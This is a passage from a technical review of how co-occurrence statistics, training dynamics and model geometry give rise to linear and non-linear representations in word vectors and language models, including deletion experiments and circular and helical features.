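Relations above the threshold had high causality at every stage of training, which is evidence that the number of examples matters more than the length of training. A relation whose pairs co-occur 97,000 times on average in 2 trillion tokens would reach OLMo-7B's threshold after 41 billion tokens. The smaller OLMo model needed about twice as many co-occurrences as the larger one, but the effect of size is uncertain because there were only three models, one of them trained on different text.

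The word "threshold" may suggest too sharp a change. Even a score that rises gradually past 0.9 crosses it at some count, so showing a real jump would require comparing how well a step and a smooth curve fit the data. The average co-occurrence count can also hide large differences within a relation. If one pair co-occurs 20,000 times and nine others 10 times each, the average is 2,009, which is above OLMo-7B's threshold even though nine of the ten facts are rare.

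### Predicting frequency from linearity

Merullo and colleagues then ran the test in reverse, training a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate how often terms appear in the training text. One version used only the language model's accuracy and the probability it gave to the correct answer. The other also used the scores of the linear map. They tested both versions on relations that were not used to fit them.

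With the map's scores, about 70% of the estimates of an object's frequency were within a factor of ten of the true count. The typical error was a factor of about 8, but rose to 67 when the scores were left out. Estimates of subject–object co-occurrence were only slightly better than always guessing the average.

They also fitted the forest on one model and applied it to another with a different training corpus. The table shows the share of estimates within a factor of ten:

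| Information used | Object frequency, OLMo to GPT-J | Object frequency, GPT-J to OLMo | Co-occurrence, OLMo to GPT-J | Co-occurrence, GPT-J to OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of the linear map | 65% | 49% | 76% | 68% |
| Probabilities of answers | 42% | 41% | 66% | 60% |
| Average frequency only | 31% | 41% | 57% | 67% |

The margins of error are 7 to 17 percentage points, so only the first column shows a clear advantage over both alternatives. That result could help estimate what a company trained a model on when the weights are available but the training data is not. It is weaker support for the hypothesis, which is about co-occurrence, because the map's scores added little to the estimates of co-occurrence. Single estimates can also be far off. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times, but the forest estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

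### A weaker correlation in a newer model

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, counted terms in the training text of a later model, OLMo-3-7B, and compared them with faithfulness across 28 relations. They used rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the relations:

| Count | Rank correlation with faithfulness |
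|---|---|
| Documents containing subject and object | 0.46 |
| Documents containing the object | 0.57 |
| Documents containing the subject | 0.14 |

The correlation with co-occurrence was again positive but much weaker than 0.82, and this time the object's frequency had a slightly stronger correlation. With 28 relations, a correlation of 0.46 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.7, so the order of the first two rows could be due to chance. Taking the logarithm of each pair's count before averaging gave 0.42, so a few very frequent pairs do not explain the weak result.

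This was not an exact replication, because Rohweder and colleagues measured faithfulness instead of causality, included relations such as the gender and religion associated with a name, and counted terms anywhere in a document. With so few relations, small errors also matter. For two relations whose answers are years, the map and the model at first seemed to agree perfectly, but only because both predicted a blank space before the digits. Leaving that error in would have lowered the paper's main correlation, described below, from 0.74 to 0.42.

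### Knowledge, number of answers and type of relation

Models learn frequent facts better, so linearity might simply reflect how well a model knows a relation. In OLMo-7B, causality correlated with co-occurrence at 0.82 and with accuracy at 0.74. If both figures cover the same relations, the correlation between causality and co-occurrence must be at least 0.52 with accuracy held fixed, however closely co-occurrence and accuracy are related. Frequency therefore seems to help predict linearity even after accounting for accuracy. The clearest example is the relation between stars and their constellations, whose pairs co-occurred about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B had 84% accuracy on this relation but only 44% causality. Such large gaps are rare, though, and in the final model accuracy and causality differed by only 11 percentage points on average.

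Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, separated knowledge from linearity more directly, using 70 relations in 11 models. They replaced each answer in a known relation with an arbitrary word, so that every European place might be paired with "crab". They then trained the model on some of the relation's subjects (the places, in this example) and tested it on the rest. The accuracy of a linear probe on the original relation, measured before this training, correlated with success on the test at 0.87–0.92. The correlation was still 0.70–0.82 when they controlled for how well the model knew the relation, how often its subjects appeared in a large text collection, and the numbers of subjects and answers. Linear readability is therefore not just another measure of knowledge or subject frequency. The study doesn't show what causes linear readability,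 and Mehri and Schütze did not count co-occurrences.

The number of possible answers is harder to rule out as an explanation. Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the least linear relations had names of people or companies as answers, and suggested that a model cannot encode so many possibilities linearly in one layer. Rohweder and colleagues' faithfulness scores fit this idea. In ten of their relations, almost every subject has its own answer, so the number of facts is close to the number of answers. The four relations with fewer than 25 facts have faithfulness of 0.79–0.92, the three with 44 to 100 facts have 0.30–0.50, and the three with about 300 to 1,000 facts have 0.05–0.07. But the small relations mostly concern countries and presidents, which are also common in text, while the largest concern chief executives and people's parents. Because frequency and the number of answers vary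 together in this dataset, we cannot tell from it which one matters.

Linearity may also depend on the type of relation. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports near-perfect linear maps for changes of word form, such as plurals, in GloVe and two newer models. Maps for encyclopedic facts and for relations between word meanings were less accurate.

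In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Some maps transferred well, including those that extract a gender from an occupation, a university degree or a personal characteristic. They conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as the country associated with something, rather than specific relations. If so, counting the pairs for one relation misses much of the relevant text, because any sentence that links a food, a city or a person to a country could help to form the same map.

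Rohweder and colleagues go further and argue that linearity depends mainly on how strongly the model associates the subject with the answer. They computed a map from the neutral prompt "France is known for", using other countries as examples, and checked how highly it ranked the model's answer to each question about France. This score, which uses no information about the relation, had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. It predicts faithfulness better than co-occurrence does, but the two may not be competing causes, since text that often mentions France and Paris together could be why "Paris" is easy to read from the model's vector for France.

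Frequency cannot be the whole explanation. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Rohweder et al., 2026) shows that linearity varies with the layer and the phrasing of the question, neither of which changes how often the facts appear in the training text.

### Which accounts would have predicted a threshold

None of the five accounts predicted in advance that linearity would depend on a particular number of co-occurrences, although two can be extended to predict such a number.

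In the log-odds account, the condition set by Jiang and colleagues depends on ratios between counts, so it includes no minimum count. Doubling every count in the text, for example, leaves the odds of "king" against "queen" unchanged. Under the gradient-descent account, more examples produce more updates, and alignment improves gradually, without a threshold. No numerical prediction follows from the linear-reader account.

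The co-occurrence account has a cut-off, because a model with K dimensions keeps only the K strongest patterns. A wider model should therefore be able to represent weaker patterns, which fits the lower threshold in the larger OLMo model. But a fixed cut-off cannot explain why a relation becomes linear partway through training, because the strength of a pattern depends on relative frequencies, which should barely change between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens of similar text.

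The theory of learning dynamics comes closest to predicting a threshold, in number of examples, that stays the same throughout training. In a linear network with a squared-error loss, the time to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to its strength. If strength is proportional to how often a pair appears per million tokens, learning time is inversely proportional to that frequency, so the network learns every pattern after about the same number of examples. A pair that appears once every 10 million tokens would reach 2,000 examples after 20 billion tokens, and one that appears once every billion would need 2 trillion.

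The derivation is post hoc, however, and it predicts only when a network learns a fact. Everything a linear network learns is linear, so the theory can't explain why a model knows some facts, such as those about constellations, but represents them non-linearly. No account explains this, though it is the most distinctive part of the evidence.

### Setting the frequencies by hand

To test whether frequency causes linearity, researchers would have to control frequency in the training text. Lee and colleagues list Merullo and colleagues' work as the only empirical analysis of when linear representations form, and nobody appears to have since published an experiment that controls frequency.

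Researchers could invent companies and chief executives, randomly assign each relation a frequency of 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 statements per fact, and add the statements to ordinary training text. Other sentences would mention the companies and people separately, so that every name appeared equally often and only how often they appeared together varied. Half the relations should have about 20 possible answers and half about 300, to separate the effect of frequency from that of the number of answers. The wording should vary equally at every frequency, because otherwise the frequent facts would also appear in more kinds of sentence.

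With 300 facts at each frequency and 30 tokens per statement, one set of relations needs about 100 million tokens. That is roughly 0.25% of the 41 billion tokens OLMo had been trained on at the earliest stage Merullo and colleagues tested. Even with the additional sentences and the second set, the inserted text would be a small part of the training text.

The analysis should compare relations that the model knows equally well. If frequency causes linearity, causality should rise with the number of statements per fact by a similar amount for relations with 20 answers and relations with 300. If the number of answers determines linearity, relations with 300 answers should stay non-linear even at 10,000 statements per fact. A further condition could link each company to its chief executive only through shared contexts, without naming both in the same document. High causality in this condition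 would mean that counting pairs measures the wrong property of the text. This could happen, since some analogies in word vectors survive the deletion of direct co-occurrences.

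## Deleting word pairs from the training text

Most of the parallel gender pattern in word vectors survives when every sentence containing both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", is removed from the training text. This suggests that the pattern does not come mainly from paired words appearing near each other. The co-occurrence account attributes it to the rest of the vocabulary, whose words also appear at different rates near male and female words.

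### Retraining on the remaining sentences

Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, started from about 106 million sentences of web text. For each of 26 relations, such as countries and their capitals, they removed every sentence containing both words of a pair, then trained new 300-dimensional word2vec vectors on the remaining sentences. In a stricter version, they removed every sentence containing any two words from the relation's whole list, so "king" no longer appeared in the same sentence as "queen", "man" or "woman".

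| Relation | Accuracy, full text | Pairs removed | Any two listed words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family (king, queen) | 91.1% | 85.0% | 69.8% |
| Nationality (Greece, Greek) | 86.4% | 80.2% | 81.3% |
| World capitals (Oman, Muscat) | 49.4% | 31.3% | 30.1% |
| Cities and US states | 14.1% | 7.7% | 8.6% |
| Average of 6 relations from Mikolov and colleagues' benchmark | 51.9% | 43.7% | 41.2% |
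| Average of 20 relations from BATS | 18.3% | 16.2% | 13.3% |

Removing sentences also makes the words rarer, which could lower accuracy. As a control, the researchers replaced each removed sentence with two new ones, each containing one word of the pair. The averages were then 43.9% and 16.4%, almost the same as without replacement, so the words' rarity does not explain the drop in accuracy.

The loss for capitals may overstate the damage to the pattern. The deletion removed sentences containing "Madrid" and "Spain" but kept those containing "Barcelona" and "Spain". When the vectors were used to complete "Australia is to Canberra as Spain is to", the closest words were "Barcelona" and "Valencia", and "Madrid" came fifth. The vectors still led from a country to one of its cities, but the deletion had favored other cities over the correct one.

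On Wikipedia, accuracy for one relation, opposites such as "before" and "after", rose from 29.4% to 44.6% after the harsher deletion, which removed 21 million of 104 million sentences. This would be very surprising if the pattern came from encountering the pairs directly.

The results also count against one reading of a theorem by Ethayarajh and colleagues. They prove that when word vectors reproduce the co-occurrence table exactly, an analogy requires the quantity

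PMI(x, y) + ln p(x, y)

to be the same for every pair in the relation, where p(x, y) is the probability that x and y appear together. Currency analogies had an accuracy of only 9.2% in their experiments, and they blame this on how rarely a country and its currency appear together in Wikipedia, with a median of 19 times. But in the experiments of Chiang and colleagues, capitals of well-known countries still reached 53.0% after the researchers had removed every sentence containing the pair, while currencies reached only 8.7% on the full text. A lack of direct co-occurrences therefore can't be the main reason why currency analogies fail. The theorem itself still holds, but vectors with 300 dimensions do not reproduce the table exactly, and this turns out to be why analogies can survive deletion.

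### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues use their attribute model to explain the survival. With d attributes, the ratio of observed to chance co-occurrence for two words is a product of d factors, one per attribute. If both values of an attribute are equally common, its factor is 1 + s when the two words share a value and 1 − s when they differ, where the strength s is between 0 and 1.

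In an example with the words "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", royalty and gender both have strength 0.5. Each attribute with the same value for both words in a pair multiplies their ratio by 1.5, and each attribute with different values multiplies it by 0.5. The ratio is therefore 2.25 for "king" with itself, 0.75 for "king" with "queen" or with "man", and 0.25 for "king" with "woman". Applying the same rule to the other three words gives a four-by-four table.

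This table has four patterns, and adding or subtracting the entries in one row gives each eigenvalue. The interaction pattern has one sign for "king" and "woman" and the opposite sign for "queen" and "man", so its eigenvalue is

2.25 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.

In the logarithmic table, the same sum is

ln 2.25 − ln 0.75 − ln 0.75 + ln 0.25 = 0,

because 2.25 × 0.25 equals 0.75 × 0.75.

| Pattern | Eigenvalue, raw ratios | Eigenvalue, logarithms |
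|---|---|---|
| Same for all four words | 4 | −1.15 |
| Royal against common | 2 | 2.20 |
| Male against female | 2 | 2.20 |
| Interaction | 1 | 0 |

The pattern that is the same for all four words cancels out of every difference, so its value doesn't affect analogies. Three-dimensional vectors built from the raw ratios keep the first three patterns, and the analogy is exact. A fourth dimension adds the interaction, which lowers the parallelism of the gender vectors to (2 − 1)/(2 + 1) = 0.33. King − man + woman is then closer to "king" and "woman" than to "queen". Vectors built from the logarithms have no interaction, so the analogy stays exact even with a fourth dimension.

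In simulations with eight attributes and 256 words, the logarithmic vectors solved every analogy once they had eight dimensions, regardless of the attributes' strengths. The raw vectors solved every analogy only when the attributes had nearly equal strengths and the vectors had certain numbers of dimensions, such as 9, enough for the constant pattern and all eight attributes, or 37, enough to add all 28 products of two attributes. When the strengths varied widely, as they seem to in real text, the raw vectors became less accurate.

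### Why deletion barely changes the main patterns

In this model, deleting the pairs means setting their entries in the logarithmic table to zero, the value expected by chance. For gender, this changes one entry in each row. The gender pattern depends on every entry in the row, so the change matters less when the vocabulary is larger. The table below gives the exact result when every attribute has strength 0.5.

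| Attributes | Words | Eigenvalue of the gender pattern | Change after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.2 | 13% |
| 8 | 256 | 141 | 1.5% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,250 | 0.2% |

"King" and "queen" no longer appear together in the altered table, but "king" still appears more often than "queen" near every other male word. The vocabulary has 256 words, so each row still has 255 entries that can be used to place its word correctly.

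In the example with 256 words, deletion also creates 127 weak patterns in which gender interacts with the other attributes, each with an eigenvalue of about 2.1. The gender vectors remain perfectly parallel if the word vectors keep only the eight attribute patterns, which excludes these weak ones. If the word vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce the whole altered table, they include all 127, and parallelism falls to 0.34. The model therefore predicts that analogies will still work after deletion at moderate dimension but fail at high dimension.

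A real vocabulary lacks most combinations of attributes, and its co-occurrence counts contain noise. Korchinski and colleagues simulated both problems together with 12 attributes, keeping a random 15% of the 4,096 possible words and adding noise to the co-occurrence table. The word vectors still solved nearly all analogies once they had 12 dimensions. Korchinski and colleagues also derived that, in a full vocabulary with d attributes, noise of standard deviation σ should break the analogies at roughly 2^(d/2)/σ dimensions. With 12 attributes and σ = 0.1, that is about 640 dimensions. Their simulations with different values of d and σ followed this rule.

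### The tests on Wikipedia

Korchinski and colleagues then built word vectors from a Wikipedia co-occurrence table for 10,000 words and tested them on their set of 19,544 analogies. The set includes grammatical relations, such as singular and plural, which Chiang and colleagues did not study. Many pairs of words never appear together, so their ratio is zero, and the logarithm of zero is not finite. Korchinski and colleagues therefore added 0.01 to every ratio before taking the logarithm.

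Accuracy rose as the researchers added dimensions, and different families became solvable at different points. On average, the logarithmic vectors did better than the raw ones, and their accuracy levelled off at high dimension. The researchers then set the entries for all pairs in one family to zero and rebuilt the vectors. Accuracy fell only slightly, even when they removed the pairs of every family at once. At high dimension, the pruned tables added noisy patterns that eventually damaged the analogies, as the model predicts. The results appear only as curves, so they can't be compared precisely with the losses in the retraining experiment.

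Setting entries to zero also changes the data less than removing sentences does. Removing a sentence that contains "king", "queen" and "crown" lowers three entries in the table, one for each pair of words, while editing the table changes only the entry for "king" and "queen". The retraining experiment is therefore stronger evidence that analogies survive deletion, but the Wikipedia test better shows how their survival depends on dimension.

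### The eigenvalues and the random-walk theory

Deleting word pairs does not distinguish this model from the older random-walk theory. In *RAND-WALK*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) model a text using a topic vector that drifts slowly as the text proceeds. At each step, a word is more likely to appear if its vector points in a similar direction to the topic vector. If word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, the PMI of two words is approximately the inner product of their vectors divided by the number of dimensions.

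Arora and colleagues explain analogies by starting from the ratio regularity that Pennington and colleagues had proposed and adding some noise. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" must then fit one equation for each word in the vocabulary, 68,430 in their experiments, but it has only a few hundred entries to adjust. With so many more equations than entries, most of the noise averages out. Their theorem shows that with 300 dimensions, the relative error falls by a factor of about 15. Deleting the direct co-occurrences of "king" and "queen" would spoil only two of the 68,430 equations, so under this theory we should also expect analogies to survive.

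Korchinski and colleagues object that the random-walk theory implies roughly equal eigenvalues, whereas those of real text vary widely. Their own model gives each attribute its own strength, so its eigenvalues should be unequal. They add that the main patterns in real text have recognisable meanings related to the analogies. The random-walk theory doesn't explain this, because an evenly spread space gives no reason for any direction to be special.

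Arora and colleagues' own measurements show how far the vectors are from an even spread. For 68,430 random vectors of similar length in 300 dimensions, the smallest eigenvalue should be about 87% of the average. In the vectors they trained, the smallest singular value was 11 and the root mean square was 34.3. Eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of singular values, so the smallest eigenvalue was about 10% of the average. The same ratio was about 51% for GloVe, 10% for the skip-gram version of word2vec and 1% for its CBOW version.

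These figures are strong evidence against an even spread, but weaker evidence against the theorem about analogies. The theorem requires only that the smallest singular value be at least some constant fraction of the root-mean-square value. Arora and colleagues regard a third as acceptable, and the theorem sets no minimum for the fraction, so a broad spectrum can satisfy it with a weaker guarantee. A more basic weakness is that the theory assumes the ratio regularity instead of explaining it. Korchinski and colleagues derive the regularity by assuming that attributes are independent, which is also a strong assumption.

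### Known results and new predictions

Korchinski and colleagues set out to explain four known observations: the main patterns of the co-occurrence table already carry meaning, analogies improve and then level off as dimensions are added, logarithms work better than raw ratios, and analogies still work after word pairs are deleted from the training text, a result that was then five years old.

The new predictions concern details such as the eigenvalues, the number of dimensions at which noise breaks the analogies, and their survival in a vocabulary that lacks most combinations of attributes. The simulations confirm these predictions, but they mainly check the mathematics because their data come from the model itself. Earlier deletion experiments used a fixed 300 dimensions, so the most informative result on real text is that pruned tables break down at high dimension.

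A riskier test would be to predict the order in which analogies appear as dimensions are added to the word vectors. Researchers could estimate the strength of attributes such as gender, tense and plural from one half of Wikipedia, then predict how many dimensions each analogy needs in vectors built from the other half. The random-walk theory predicts no particular order because its eigenvalues are equal.

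### Months that never appear together

Karkada and colleagues ran a similar deletion on the names of the months, whose word vectors form a circle in calendar order. They describe the experiment as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they actually edited a Wikipedia co-occurrence table for 25,000 words, setting every pair of months to the co-occurrence expected by chance. They then built 1,000-dimensional vectors from the edited table. The months still formed a circle in the correct order, except for "May", whose other meaning distorts its position. The inner products between the months' vectors were also close to the deleted co-occurrence values.

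In the theory, vectors with as many dimensions as there are words would reproduce the altered table exactly, and the months would look unrelated. The circle can survive only because 1,000 dimensions are too few to record the deletion accurately.

The proposed reason is that many other words carry information about the season. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the rest of the vocabulary still places each month at a time of year. In the mathematical version, each seasonal word i has a preferred time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

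P(i | t) = P(i)·(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is largest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words occur independently once the time is fixed, averaging over the year makes the co-occurrence of two words depend only on the gap between their preferred times. The table's seasonal patterns then have eigenvalues proportional to the number of seasonal words, N. The deletion changes only 12 × 12 entries, however large the vocabulary is.

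If g is a weak cosine wave and the N words, including the months, are spread evenly over the year, the deletion can shift the main seasonal eigenvalue by at most 12/N of its value. If the months are the only seasonal words, N = 12 and the pattern can disappear completely. With 1,200 seasonal words, the shift is at most 1%.

Karkada and colleagues tested the explanation by building vectors from small tables of only the months and a few other words, again with no information about which months appear together. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, and 100 gave a very accurate circle. The words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not recover the order. With seasonal words, the error was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of words added.

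The researchers chose the seasonal words by how strongly their vectors aligned with the circle of months in the original data, so the selection already used the geometry that the words were supposed to recover. This makes the success of the seasonal words less impressive. Words drawn at random from the vocabulary are a fairer test, and they also reduced the error as their number grew, though more slowly. This suggests that many ordinary words carry a little seasonal information.

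Researchers could test the explanation more directly with the opposite deletion, keeping the co-occurrences between months but setting those between months and all other words to chance levels. If the circle depends on the wider vocabulary, it should weaken or disappear at moderate dimension, because a pattern shared by only 12 words may be too weak to rank among the 1,000 patterns the vectors keep. The retraining experiment provides weak evidence of this for gender. Removing only the pairs lowered the score on family analogies by 6 percentage points, but removing every sentence with any two of the 46 family words lowered it by 21. Adding replacement sentences recovered only 3 of those points, so most of the extra loss came from the missing co-occurrences rather than from the words becoming rarer.

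### From word vectors to transformers

All of these deletion experiments used word vectors, which depend only on which pairs of words appear near each other. Chiang and colleagues left models that read whole contexts to future work. Karkada and colleagues found the same circle of months in the transformer Gemma 2 2B, but it had been trained on ordinary text, with no pairs deleted. The match shows that a transformer's geometry can resemble the geometry of co-occurrence, but not that the two have the same cause or that the transformer's geometry would remain if the pairs were deleted.

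A language model can also use context to separate a word's meanings, which a table of word pairs cannot do. "May", which is both a month and a verb, is out of place among the months in word vectors, and also in Gemma when the prompt is only that word. When the prompt begins "The month of the year is", this distortion fades as the vector passes through Gemma's layers.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examines attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a transformer. Attention averaged over a large body of text correlated strongly with how often words co-occur, and these averages accounted for much of how a word's average vector changes from layer to layer. Attention is therefore a plausible way for co-occurrence to shape the geometry of a transformer's representations, at least for vectors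 averaged over many contexts.

*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) found that co-occurrence matters less as training continues. The experiments measured how much a token for something in the speaker's surroundings helped a model predict the matching word. Early in training, this benefit tracked how often the two tokens had appeared in the same 512-token chunk. Later improvements diverged from those counts, both in transformers and Mamba-2, a different type of language model. The experiments measured predictions rather than parallel directions, but the result suggests that a theory based on word pairs may describe a model better early in training than at the end.

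Co-occurrence may not be necessary for meaningful geometry either. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) studies artificial tasks in which each context has only one correct next token, so overlapping next-token probabilities cannot draw contexts with related meanings together. It describes a geometry based on meaning that is transient in next-token prediction. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses Wikipedia counts to extend the co-occurrence account to hierarchies of nouns, one of the cases that the attribute model leaves out.

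A deletion experiment in a transformer would have to separate the words more thoroughly than the word2vec experiment did. Removing sentences that contain both words would not be enough, because a transformer can connect "king" in one sentence with "queen" several sentences later. Removing every training sequence that contains both "man" and "woman" would discard a great deal of text and change the subject matter of the rest. Researchers could avoid this problem by adding 100 pairs of made-up job titles, one male and one female, and never putting both members of a pair in the same training sequence. The titles would appear with the usual gendered words, such as "he" and "her", in one version of the text, and with no indication of gender in the other.

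The co-occurrence account predicts that the differences between paired titles will be parallel to king minus queen in the first version but not in the second. Finding parallel vectors in the first version would extend the deletion result to transformers, but it would not favour the co-occurrence account over the log-odds or gradient-descent accounts, which also allow a model to learn gender from the surrounding words. If those vectors were not parallel even though the model predicted "he" and "she" correctly after the new titles, that would be a serious problem for applying the co-occurrence account to language models.

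## Whether the explanations predict the known non-linear representations

One direction is enough to represent gender in the examples so far, because gender has only two values there. The months need more than one, since December is as close to January as to November, and language models arrange them in a circle. They also place numbers on a spiral. Some small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time, record token order in the lengths of vectors rather than their directions. Lee and colleagues list all three among the counterexamples to the strong hypothesis that every feature is a linear direction.

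The five explanations were developed to account for linear directions, not these exceptions. The exceptions are a useful test because a good explanation of linear directions should also predict when networks use something else.

### A circle is linear in two dimensions

Suppose month x lies at an angle of 30x degrees on a circle. A linear probe with two outputs can read the cosine and sine of that angle exactly, and together they identify the month. But the circle has no single direction for "one month later". Each step to the next month is rotated 30 degrees from the previous step, so neighbouring steps have a cosine similarity of 0.87, steps three months apart are perpendicular, and steps six months apart are opposite. The difference between two particular months, such as July minus January, can still point the same way in every sentence and every language.

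*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) defines features that need several dimensions. A feature is reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude are an example of the first kind, and dog breeds of the second. A circle is irreducible because its coordinates constrain each other. For example, if the cosine is 1, the sine must be 0.

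Engels and colleagues agree that circular features are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace. Circles therefore contradict the claim that features are one-dimensional, but not the claim that features add together and scale with intensity.

### Circles for days and months

To find such features, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped similar directions in GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and ranked the clusters by how hard they were to split. The cluster for weekdays ranked 9th, the one for years of the twentieth century 15th, and the one for months 28th. In each cluster, the words lay around a circle in the correct order.

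They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right. The researchers moved the vector for the day or month to another point on the circle and replaced its components outside the circle's plane with their average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did, so the circle carries most of the information about the day or month in the question.

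They also found that "very late on Monday" lay slightly closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" did, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found little support for this in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved a day's vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. The phrase "very rainy", which doesn't refer to time, moved it by a similar amount. Moving the vector along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted. In ordinary web text, the vectors clustered around seven points, with almost none in between. An explanation of the weekday circle therefore has to account for the order of seven points, but not for a continuous ring.

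### Spirals for numbers

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied sums of two numbers below 100 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. It models the internal vector for a number a as a fixed matrix multiplied by a list of nine values: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first value places the numbers along a line and each cosine–sine pair wraps them around a circle, so the numbers form a helix. This helix is another code that is linear in several dimensions.

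To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's vector with the helix point for the right one, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. The helix raised the score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's real vector, 6.13 for that vector's nine main components and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms as the helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. On three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the main components, so the vectors probably have structure that the helix misses.

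Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers by rotating. On the circle with period 10, for example, 7 lies at 252 degrees and 5 at 180 degrees. The angles add up to 432 degrees, which is the same position as 72 degrees. This is where 2 lies, the last digit of 7 + 5 = 12.

### A code that a linear probe cannot read

The non-linear code found in recurrent networks is a different kind of exception. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random tokens and then repeat them in order. A GRU has a single internal vector, called its state, and uses learned gates to control how much each new token changes it. After the last input token, the state must hold the whole sequence.

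The researchers first expected each position in the sequence to have its own linear subspace. When that failed in the smaller networks, they tried a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens. They tested both ideas by copying the contents of a subspace from one sequence to another and checking whether the network repeated the edited sequence correctly.

| Size of state | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair of tokens | Magnitude code |
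|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The smallest networks repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly, but neither linear hypothesis explained how they did it. Csordás and colleagues noticed that the gates in these networks closed gradually as the sequence went on. This suggested that a token's representation has the same direction at every position but a different size, which they compare to the layers of an onion.

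A single number is enough to show how this works. Let two tokens, t₁ and t₂, each be +1 or −1, and store them as

h = t₁ + 0.1·t₂.

The four possible values are 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1. The sign of h gives the first token, and the sign of what remains after subtracting that token's contribution gives the second. No single threshold on h gives the second token correctly in all four cases. The GRU can do the subtraction because it receives each token it outputs as its next input.

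The last column of the table shows the results of testing this code by adding a vector that depends only on the position, the old token and the new one. This edit also works in large networks that have linear subspaces, so its success alone does not show which code a network uses. The evidence is stronger for the smallest networks because the linear edits failed in them. Linear probes and small non-linear networks also failed to read the sequence from a 64-dimensional state, while a probe that removed one token at a time read it almost perfectly.

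Switching the second token always adds 0.2 to h, so the concept vectors are still parallel, as in the earlier example of two features stored in one number. The code is therefore an exception to linear readability, but it does not contradict the theorems about parallel concept vectors.

The GRU result is more of a problem for the linear-reader account, because a GRU's gates and output layer all multiply the state by a matrix, yet this did not make every stored token linearly readable. The output layer needs only one token at a time, and a defender could point out that this token is linearly readable when it is needed, but that is true of any accurate network with a linear output layer.

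Two comparisons support a broader version of the account, in which the code depends on what the reader can do. Networks of the same small size learned linear codes when they did not receive their own outputs as inputs, and so could not remove one token at a time. Larger networks learned linear codes even with this feedback. Csordás and colleagues point out that a linear code must distinguish about 300 combinations of token and position, while the magnitude code needs only 30 directions. A linear reader therefore seems to make linear codes more likely, but not certain, when the network is large enough for them. Nobody predicted the size at which the networks would switch to linear codes, but researchers could now try to predict it for longer sequences or more tokens.

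### What each account predicted

| Account | Circles for days and months | Spirals for numbers | Magnitude code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-reader | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden if every stored feature must be linearly readable, otherwise allowed |
| Log-odds | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Gradient-descent | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Co-occurrence | Derived after their discovery | Allowed if the text has matching patterns | No prediction |
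| Learning-dynamics | No prediction for language models | No prediction | No prediction |

The log-odds and gradient-descent theorems concern concepts with two values. They can cover the contrast between January and February in different contexts, but they don't determine how all twelve months are arranged relative to one another. Lee and colleagues note that theories based on pairs of opposites also don't naturally cover some simpler features, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no opposite.

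Extending the gradient-descent account to twelve values would not by itself produce a circle. If each context determines one month and rules out the other eleven equally, nothing distinguishes neighbouring months from distant ones, and the most even arrangement puts all twelve at the same distance from each other. The calendar order must come from somewhere else, most plausibly the text.

Yang and colleagues' theory also deals with two-valued concepts. An earlier theory of learning dynamics came closer to predicting non-linear representations. According to Karkada and colleagues, Saxe and colleagues showed in 2019 that a linear network forms circular representations when it learns from artificial data arranged in a cycle. That result came five years before Engels and colleagues reported circles in language models, but it did not address natural text.

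The co-occurrence account makes no prediction about the magnitude code, because the tokens were random and no pair appeared together more often than chance. The softmax theorems concern only the next output, while the code stores tokens that the network will use several steps later.

### Why co-occurrence puts the months in a circle

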